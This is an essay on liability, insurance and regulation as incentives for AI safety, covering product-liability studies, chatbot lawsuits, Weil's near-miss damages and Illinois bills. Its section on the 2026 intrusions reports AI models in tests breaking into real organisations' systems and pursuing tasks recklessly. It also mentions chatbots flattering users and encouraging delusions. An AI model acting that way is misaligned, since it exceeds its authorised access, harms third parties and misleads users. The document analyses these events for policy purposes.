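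- *Small aircraft.* Manufacturers' liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before. One study even found that strict liability raised the accident rate, because new planes became more expensive and people went on flying old ones.
- *Cars.* A statistical study of the years 1950 to 1988 found no measurable effect on road deaths. Its author, John Graham, also examined five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank. Liability sometimes hastened the solution, but Graham thought that other pressures would eventually have produced it in every case.
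- *A childhood vaccine.* Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies cannot show how safe products would be if injured customers had no claim, because they examine only the move from negligence to stricter product liability. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual, because a plane must be safe to be useful to its buyer and biology limits how far a manufacturer can redesign a vaccine. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1983 study based on interviews with executives at large firms. It found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave companies no clear idea of what to change.

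They also question whether anyone can separate these pressures. A lawsuit may uncover the documents behind a newspaper story, which then leads regulators to act. A study could then attribute a safety improvement to bad publicity when the lawsuit caused it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that lawsuits can improve safety indirectly in this way.

Goldberg and Zipursky's reply convincingly defends keeping some liability, but it does not show that more liability would improve safety. The case for liability is stronger for AI than for aircraft, because no American regulator certifies chatbots before release. Polinsky and Shavell also concede that customers put little pressure on a manufacturer when a harm is small, hard to attribute or slow to appear. Tort claims over these harms usually fail too, so a developer that expects no lawsuit over them can often expect to lose no customers either.

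### What lawsuits do to the rest of a company's work

Liability can make a company withdraw from a market instead of improving its product. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) describes what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could still pay damages. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar suits. Many suppliers then stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant, and patenting of other implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices.

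DuPont's own innovation did not suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before counting any injuries avoided. They think the same could happen in AI, where many small companies build on a few large suppliers. Goldman fears something similar from the *Garcia* ruling.

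A later study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), comes closer to testing for diversion. It followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Mass lawsuits over a category of device lasted seven years on average. During that time, the company being sued became about 40% less likely to apply to market a new product in that category, and its rivals' applications in the category fell by about half as much.

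The company's applications in other categories did not fall, and they rose slightly elsewhere in the same medical specialty, which suggests that lawsuits had not drained resources across the whole company. People in the industry told Galasso and Luo that large companies tend to assign staff and money by division. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis supports much the same arrangement as a way to keep one task from crowding out another.

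The lawsuits also seem to have improved safety. While the suits lasted, companies filed more patents that mentioned safety or technical problems. For devices introduced during or after the suits, deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of later problem reports. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient.

Their study counts new products rather than safety work. A company could apply to sell as many heart valves as before and still move its best safety testers to the hip implants that patients were suing over. No study seems to track whether companies move safety staff or spending from harms that don't lead to lawsuits to harms that do. Samwer's *When Less Liability Leads to More Care* applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to liability and shows that this diversion is possible in theory, but not how often it happens.

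Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits depend on what the public can see. Between 1999 and 2019, American regulators let manufacturers send some reports of device problems to a database that the public could not search. Only the public reports predicted lawsuits. A company can therefore avoid paying for a serious type of injury because only the company and its regulator know how common it is. Similarly, many signs of trouble with chatbots are in conversations that only the user and the developer can read.

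### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI made three main rounds of changes for young users, and each came at a time when the company faced several kinds of pressure.

| Date | Change | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Limits on sexual conversations with minors | Megan Garcia sued on the same day |
| December 2024 | Plans for parental controls and notices about time spent | Two Texas families had sued three days earlier, and Texas's attorney general announced an investigation |
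| October 2025 | Ban on open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November | More families had sued, regulators and newspapers were investigating, and lawmakers were acting |

The timing closely links the 2024 changes to the lawsuits. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that Character.AI introduced the limits on sexual dialogue the day Garcia sued. But a company can hardly design such limits in a day, so the suit probably affected when Character.AI announced them more than whether it developed them. In December the company still had no working parental controls. Dataconomy (2024) reports that parents could not see how their children used the app, and that the parents who sued had not known their children used it.

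The ban is harder to explain, because it came a year after the first suit. Five months before the ban, Judge Conway had let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into Character.AI and six other companies in September. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that journalists had just found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child. California passed a law on companion chatbots that month, and two senators proposed a national ban for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own.

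Character.AI said it was banning teens from speaking to its chatbots in response to news reports, regulators' questions, safety experts and parents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Character.AI will ban teens from speaking to its chatbots* (2025). It did not list the lawsuits as a reason, but this is weak evidence that they had no influence, because a defendant has reason not to connect a safety change with a case it is fighting. Many American courts restrict the use of later fixes as proof of an earlier fault, but the rules vary between states. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks the timing suggests that lawyers influenced the change, but the timing is at least as strong evidence for the influence of regulators and legislators.

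Whatever its cause, the ban was expensive. It affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE, and the company was already losing money. The ban also protected children who were unlikely ever to sue. It applies in Australia too, according to the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, although the best-known lawsuits were American.

The ban left the product largely unchanged for adults. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban did not address the design features that make users of any age emotionally dependent. Jain also worried about how teenagers would be affected by suddenly losing chatbots they depended on. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about whether the company could reliably identify minors.

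### OpenAI's parental controls, age prediction and crisis handling

OpenAI's changes came faster, and some of them came before any family had sued it over a death.

| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | Reminders to take breaks, and a promise to detect distress better | Newspapers had reported that ChatGPT was encouraging delusions |
| 26 August 2025 | Plans for parental controls and better crisis handling | The Raines sued on the same day, and the press covered Adam's death |
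| 16 September 2025 | Plan to estimate users' ages from their behaviour | The FTC had opened its inquiry five days earlier, and Matthew Raine testified to the Senate that day |
| 29 September 2025 | Launch of parental controls | California's legislature had passed its chatbot bill |
| October 2025 | Report on a model update for users in distress | California's governor signed the bill |
| January 2026 | Wide release of age prediction | Seven more suits had followed in November, and California's law had just taken effect |

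The *Raine* lawsuit very probably sped up OpenAI's parental controls, which the company released about a month later. Nobody can say how much of this was due to the prospect of paying damages and how much to the publicity. OpenAI also had an unusual reason to please the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because it was restructuring its business and needed them not to oppose the plan. On 5 September both wrote to the company about the safety of young users.

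The effects of new statutes are also hard to separate from those of liability. California's law requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A company that complies may want to avoid lawsuits, obey the law, or both.

Meta is a rough comparison because it was not a defendant in the suits over chatbot deaths. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were wrong and had been removed. By October it had announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters. This suggests that bad press and political attention can lead a company to add parental controls without a lawsuit over a death, much as Graham found for cars. But Meta already faced thousands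 of suits over social media and could easily imagine more.

Customers' complaints can also change a company's product quickly, but they can make it riskier as well as safer. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it, after users complained that it flattered them too much. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, but soon restored it for paying customers after users who had grown attached to it objected. Families later blamed GPT-4o for several deaths.

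### Why developers work on catastrophic risk

Developers published plans to address the risk of biological weapons before plans to address suicide, the reverse of what they would have done if they cared only about expected liability. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, all before Garcia filed the first of the chatbot death suits. These documents describe dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control, and the safeguards each company intends to apply.

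Some of this work is costly. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with filters to block requests for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, although no court had ordered such filters and the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. A version that Anthropic had tested in research made its model 23.7% more expensive to run.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. In December 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

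Several motives other than liability could explain this work.

AI researchers are scarce and many could easily find another job, so a company that ignored their fears about AI would find it harder to keep its staff. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Some founders and managers share these fears.

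Companies may also work on safety to protect their reputations. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. Businesses that let an AI system write code and use their computers have good reason to choose a developer they trust.

*Expected regulation.* Governments obtained voluntary safety promises from leading developers in 2023 and 2024, partly as an alternative to immediate legislation. A California law later made the largest developers publish their plans for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, June 2026) identified the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a risk to investors.

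AI developers would have some incentive to prevent catastrophes even without tort law, because a catastrophe could destroy the company. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. If a catastrophe would wipe out that value, a 1-in-10,000 chance of one each year costs shareholders an expected $175 million a year. They bear this loss whether courts, customers or governments ruin the company.

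Investors can also discourage safety work, since safeguards may delay products. Before Anthropic's share prospectus became public, Morningstar advised investors to check it for past safety incidents and for signs that stronger safeguards could slow releases. Morningstar also listed legal liability as one of several consequences it expected from a safety failure, along with tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost trust.

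A prospectus is weak evidence of what drives safety work. American law makes a company liable to investors if its prospectus contains a serious misstatement or leaves out an important risk, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. This liability gives Anthropic a reason to describe its safety work accurately, but not necessarily to do more of it.

Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November 2026. At that rate, the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay authors over pirated books is about eight days' revenue. Payments of that size are unlikely to explain why it delayed training a model.

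### Neglect, diversion or spillover?

The evidence that companies neglect harms that carry little liability is clearest for diffuse harms. OpenAI's original framework tracked the risk that a model would become dangerously persuasive, along with the risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion and said it would address it through rules on how people may use its products. Nobody can normally sue over a manipulated public debate, so the decision is consistent with neglect. It does not prove that low liability was the reason, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

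Developers have not ignored catastrophic risk, but they may still do too little about it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who helped lead it, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team five months before Garcia sued Character.AI, so it cannot have taken the resources away to deal with chatbot death suits. Whether developers do enough today depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A budget of several hundred million dollars a year would be generous if the chance were one in a million and far too small if it were one in a hundred.

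There is some evidence that safety work prompted by suits over one psychological harm also reduces related harms. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 80% in conversations that showed emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Dependence without a diagnosed illness seldom supports a tort claim, so users who could not have sued may have benefited. But OpenAI set the standards and graded the responses itself, and several families had also complained about dependence, which may have prompted that work directly. There is no comparable evidence that suits over suicide have reduced the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control.

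No one has yet shown that liability diverts resources from other safety work. The device companies' experience suggests that a large firm can face years of lawsuits without cutting its other projects, and AI developers have grown much faster than those firms. But AI developers share scarce people and computing power across many kinds of safety work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, who would run its catastrophic risk framework. Announcing the job, Sam Altman mentioned both the effect of models on mental health and their growing ability to find security flaws. If one office handles both problems, lawsuits over suicide could bring it more money or take up more of its time. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI published how many people and how much computing power it assigned to each problem.

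## Can the law charge for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe?

A developer that causes a catastrophe may have too little money to pay for it, and courts rarely award damages for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. Gabriel Weil proposes charging the developer for the risk after a near miss that did only limited harm. Other proposals would have insurers or the government collect money from developers before any harm occurs.

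### Punitive damages for near misses

In Weil's clinical trial example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into testing a risky drug. Suppose that 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe too large to insure, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk was

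0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

Weil would add this $2 billion as punitive damages, which gives each participant $20 million on top of the $100,000.

The calculation requires a threshold between harms that ordinary damages can cover and larger harms that they cannot. Weil told AXRP that existing insurance policies cover only up to about $10 billion. Courts could start with a low threshold and raise it for a company that proves it can insure more. A developer with a $100 billion policy would then face ordinary damages for harm up to that amount, and only larger harms would count toward the punitive award.

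A $2 billion award is the right charge only if the deployment was almost certain to cause a near miss. If a near miss was less likely, the developer will often take the risk and pay nothing. The award must be larger to make up for this, just as ordinary damages must be larger when some injurers escape liability.

| Chance that the deployment leads to a near-miss award | Award needed for an expected payment of $2 billion |
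|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion |
| 25% | $8 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |
| 2% | $100 billion |

Weil's account allows for this, since it spreads the charge for catastrophic risk over the cases in which the company can pay. But a developer with $50 billion could not pay the award in the last row, so the scheme works only when near misses are fairly common. Weil accepts that dangers without near misses need other policies. If near misses are common, the rule could work without any company ever paying, because companies would already have changed their behavior to avoid an award.

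### Could a court make such an award?

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. A developer that tested its system and sincerely thought it safe was neither malicious nor reckless, even if the risk was large. Weil would drop the requirement because compensation can be too low to deter a company, whether it is careful or reckless. Courts did not adopt a similar proposal by Polinsky and Shavell, and Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the near-miss rule. With a statute, companies would also know the rule before the first incident, whereas judges can announce one only by deciding a case.

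Legislation cannot remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to 1, with $2 billion in punitive damages and $10 million in compensation. At 9 to 1, the punitive damages would be $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

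An older case helps Weil more. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, and several justices relied on the much greater harm the defendant's scheme could have caused. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. The Court later held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the case, and almost all the victims of a catastrophe would be such people.

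The size of the risk would be hard to prove. If the participants' expert put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the company's expert put it at 0.002%, the award could be anything from $20 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the risk, that a jury at least knows how the system failed, and that juries need only be right on average.

That is not quite enough when a company's assets are limited. Suppose half of all juries would award $200 million and half $3.8 billion. The average award is $2 billion, but a company with $1 billion in assets would pay only $600 million on average, because it can't pay more than it has. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024), which proposes government insurance, adds that developers would learn little from such erratic awards about which risks to reduce. They might decide that hiring good lawyers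 is a safer investment than safety research.

Companies could also prevent the small incidents that lead to awards without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil replies that the award should depend on how much precautions against the small harm would also reduce that risk. If the cheapest way to avoid another drug-trial lawsuit is to stop the system from recruiting patients, the catastrophic risk stays the same and the punitive damages should be close to zero. If the cheapest way is to train the system not to deceive people, the damages should be close to the full $2 billion.

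This removes the extra reward for narrow fixes, but it does not charge developers for the risk that remains after those fixes. A developer with a cheap narrow fix would pay little for the catastrophic risk, however large. Juries would also have to judge how well a precaution nobody took would have worked against a disaster that never happened.

### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anthropic described four cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported intrusions by models from Meta and Google, and OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

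The affected organisations' main loss was probably the staff time they spent investigating and securing their systems. No court has awarded damages over any of these intrusions. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a count about how the company tested autonomous agents, but the plaintiff is a state rather than a victim.

A victim would have trouble suing under existing law. A federal computer-crime statute lets companies recover the cost of investigating an intrusion once their losses reach $5,000, but it requires intentional access. A developer would argue that it meant its model to attack only a simulation. California's trespass law requires damage to the computer or interference with how it works. A negligence claim could fail because the loss was purely economic.

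If one victim spent $200,000 and overcame these difficulties, the punitive damages under Weil's rule would depend almost entirely on what else the jury thought might have happened.

| Chance that the test would cause $1 trillion of harm | Punitive damages |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |

Nobody knows which row is closest. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide their actions. A jury could see the recklessness as a sign of greater danger and still find the lack of concealment reassuring.

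The jury would also have to choose between two kinds of precaution. Disconnecting the test computers from the internet would prevent a repeat but do nothing about a reckless model after its release. Training the model to stop when it detects signs that a target is real could help both in testing and after release. If the jury considered only disconnection, the cheaper precaution, it would award much less.

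A large award would give victims a reason to sue over small losses, but it would also give developers a reason to keep quiet about intrusions that nobody else had noticed. Charging developers for near misses therefore requires a legal duty to report them.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and to carry more of it for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover the model or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. Developers would therefore pay for the risk from the day of release, even if no near miss occurred.

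Insurance would also require someone outside the company to assess the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a winner's curse, in which the companies that most underestimate the risk are the most eager to release models. The threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a company that is sure nothing will go wrong, but that company would still have to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

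The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for accidents at American nuclear power plants. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. Plant operators contribute to the industry's share only after an accident uses up the insurers' share. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million and did not draw on the industry's share. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain.

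*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI incidents that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be liable without proof of carelessness, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. They alone would be liable, even if another company had contributed to the accident. This would reduce litigation and let insurers concentrate their money on one policy for each developer, but it would give a hospital or bank less reason to use a dangerous model carefully.

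Trout argues that a liability cap well above developers' assets, combined with compulsory insurance, makes them pay for more of the risk. A cap seems to protect developers from the consequences of the worst disasters, but Trout argues that their limited assets already do so. The developer with $50 billion and a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an example, assuming that insurers charge only the expected cost of a claim.

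| Arrangement | Developer's expected cost each year |
|---|---|
| Liability without insurance | $5 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $10 billion, no cap | $6 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $200 billion, with liability capped there | $20 million |
| Full expected harm | $100 million |

Suppose a precaution costing $8 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. Without insurance, it saves the developer only $2.5 million, so the developer skips it. With $200 billion of insurance, it saves the developer $10 million in premiums, provided the insurer can see that it has been taken. An equally effective precaution costing $20 million would save society $50 million, but it would still cost the developer more than it saves in premiums.

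Trout gives $200 billion as an example of a cap above which further increases would mostly reduce AI development instead of making it safer. But insuring just one developer for that amount would take more than a quarter of the capital the world's reinsurers held in 2025. Compulsory insurance on this scale would need a pool funded by the industry, the government or both.

Trout expects insurers to help prevent accidents as well as collect premiums. Nuclear accidents are too rare for insurers to rely on statistics, so they model how an accident might happen, send engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations. Because the insurers pool their money, no competitor can profit from research that one insurer has paid for. Plant operators also inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them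 to the company's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives left as a result.

Weil thinks nuclear power is the wrong model because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, and regulators can require it, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. Weil therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, which a liability cap transfers to the public. This is a good argument against a low cap, but not against compulsory insurance, which Weil and Trout both support. Private insurers can't cover the worst outcomes anyway.

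The government would probably help the victims of a huge disaster whatever the law said. If it formally promises to pay for losses above the cap, it can ask for something in return, such as better security or a share of the premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that a badly designed promise would encourage developers to take risks at the public's expense. It also says that insurance does not help much with diffuse harms, because insurers have little reason to prevent harms that seldom lead to claims.

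### A fee for each training run

Trout proposes a government insurance programme for risks that no private insurer can cover. Developers of the largest models would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on that run's risk. The government charged nuclear operators a fee too, but calculated it from each plant's maximum power output. An operator could therefore lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

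To price AI risk better, the government would survey experts, including those who work for the developers, using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 10,000, but the typical prediction was 20%. Their answer scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.69, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.29.

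The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Experts who privately believe the risk is high usually expect more agreement with that view than other experts do, so they expect an honest answer to be surprisingly common. Experts also earn points for accurate predictions.

A developer would still want to understate the risk to pay less. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when the government sets that developer's fee, and ensuring that most respondents are independent. The method could then reveal what experts believe, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of them share. If the questions cover only models of a given size, developers can lower their fees only by training smaller models, which repeats the flaw in the nuclear fees.

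Some of the money would go back into safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects with many supporters. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer alone gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula encourages research that several developers find useful, but developers could abuse it by secretly agreeing to fund one another's projects.

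### Liability or regulation?

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) offers four criteria for choosing between liability and safety regulation. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and when it costs less to run because courts act only after harm. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. These criteria help show where Weil disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues.

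| Criterion | Weil | Van der Merwe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developers know more than regulators, so they should choose the precautions | Developers know more, but liability may discourage them from looking for risks |
| Ability to pay | Near-miss damages and insurance can make up for limited assets | Regulators should require precautions against harms too large to pay for |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Most serious AI harms will be concentrated and traceable | Many victims will be unable to trace the harm or prove its cause |
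| Running costs | Strict liability spares courts from defining reasonable care | Lawsuits are slow and technical, though the threat of one also encourages care |

The criteria for choosing between liability and regulation conflict when AI risk is catastrophic. Regulators know too little to specify everything a developer should do, but the developer could not pay for the harm if its own choices proved wrong. Shavell recommends using both when the criteria conflict. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree, but would choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use regulation to fill gaps, such as the risks of publishing a model that anyone can modify.

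Weil argues that strict liability would push developers to discover new precautions, while regulators can require only known ones. Weil thinks rules would add little for known precautions, since a developer facing liability would take them anyway. The configuration mistake behind Anthropic's intrusions is some evidence against this. Keeping a test system off the internet is a familiar precaution, yet a company that takes catastrophic risk seriously failed to make sure the system was offline. A rule requiring someone to check the connection would have applied regardless of how anyone estimated future liability.

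Weil would keep strict liability even for AI services that benefit third parties. Governments could reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and developers would still have to pay for the risks.

### Private regulators in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, a policy writer, rejects both a central regulator and liability for most misuse of AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a government agency would become a target for every profession threatened by AI. He thinks courts would be no better, because jurors with no technical training would set the first standards in whichever cases happened to reach trial, and plaintiffs would sue the richest company involved rather than the one most at fault.

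Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones. People can't sue a phone company when a criminal uses its network for fraud, and intelligence has even more uses than a telephone. Ball thinks that if developers had to pay whenever misuse was foreseeable, their liability would be almost unlimited.

Under Ball's alternative, a public commission would license several private regulators. A developer could choose one, meet its safety standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort over other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission could revoke a regulator's licence for serious negligence, and every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its protection. This should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. But the commission might hesitate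 to revoke a licence, because that would also hurt developers that had done nothing wrong.

Unlike telephone companies, AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, and they can often detect dangerous use, as OpenAI allegedly did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that protecting companies from liability in exchange for compliance gives them little reason to exceed the required standard. That would be especially harmful in a field where the best precautions are still unknown.

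Ball's protection would not cover the 2026 intrusions. Ball accepts that OpenAI should be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people, because no customer would have misused the model.

### Three bills in Illinois

Illinois lawmakers considered several of these ideas in 2026. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected some developers from liability for "critical harms". The bill applied this term to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, if a model helped create or use a weapon of mass destruction or acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety plan and a transparency report and follow the plan. The protection would not have covered harm the developer caused intentionally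 or recklessly.

The $1 billion threshold could have rewarded developers for failing to limit damage. If a developer's carelessness let an AI agent destroy property, the developer might owe the full amount for $900 million in damage but nothing for $1.1 billion. An emergency shutdown system that reduced the damage from $1.1 billion to $900 million could therefore cost the developer $900 million. Many leading developers could pay either amount, so the bill would have removed liability for harms that liability can still deter.

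OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it would reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Weil, quoted in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, said the bill offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. The Senate sent the bill back to a committee in May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

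Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. The bill as introduced gave injured children no new right to sue, although Munis reported that it would make developers liable for harm to children. The bill required safety plans, incident reports and audits, and let the state's attorney general seek penalties. It also prohibited large developers from using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

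SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 as introduced | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages claims | Blocks many claims for critical harms | No new claim | No new claim |
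| Independent audit | Not required | Every year | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | None | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | No duty to report | Reportable if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Not reportable as a loss of control |
| Highest penalty for developers | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

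Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The maximum penalty is small for the companies concerned. Anthropic, for example, earned $3 million about every 25 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

SB 315 would do little to uncover near misses like those of summer 2026. A developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or physically injures someone. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test for such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, so the second duty would probably not have applied to them. SB 3261 would have covered more incidents of this kind.

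SB 315 creates no private right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summary, but it may still help people who bring ordinary negligence claims. Developers must publish a version of each audit report, and a plaintiff could use a failure the auditor found as evidence of carelessness.

### What Congress could change

Federal law can override both state statutes and state tort law. In 2025, US senators introduced two bills that would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers who publish technical information about their models from many suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use AI. Neither bill would solve the problem of a developer that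 cannot pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Other proposals would limit what states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from enforcing many of their AI laws. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order, which cannot abolish state tort law by itself, also asked for a federal bill to override conflicting state laws, with an exception for child safety.

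In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress bar states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If that ban covered damages as well as fines, it could end lawsuits like those over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Developers would then have less reason to prevent misuse, including misuse that could lead to a catastrophe.

A federal safety law could block lawsuits even if Congress did not intend it to. Judges sometimes decide that a set of regulations has replaced tort law in the same field. The airline passengers who sued CrowdStrike lost because of an airline deregulation law. Weil told AXRP that any federal AI law should therefore include a savings clause, a sentence stating that the law does not block tort claims.
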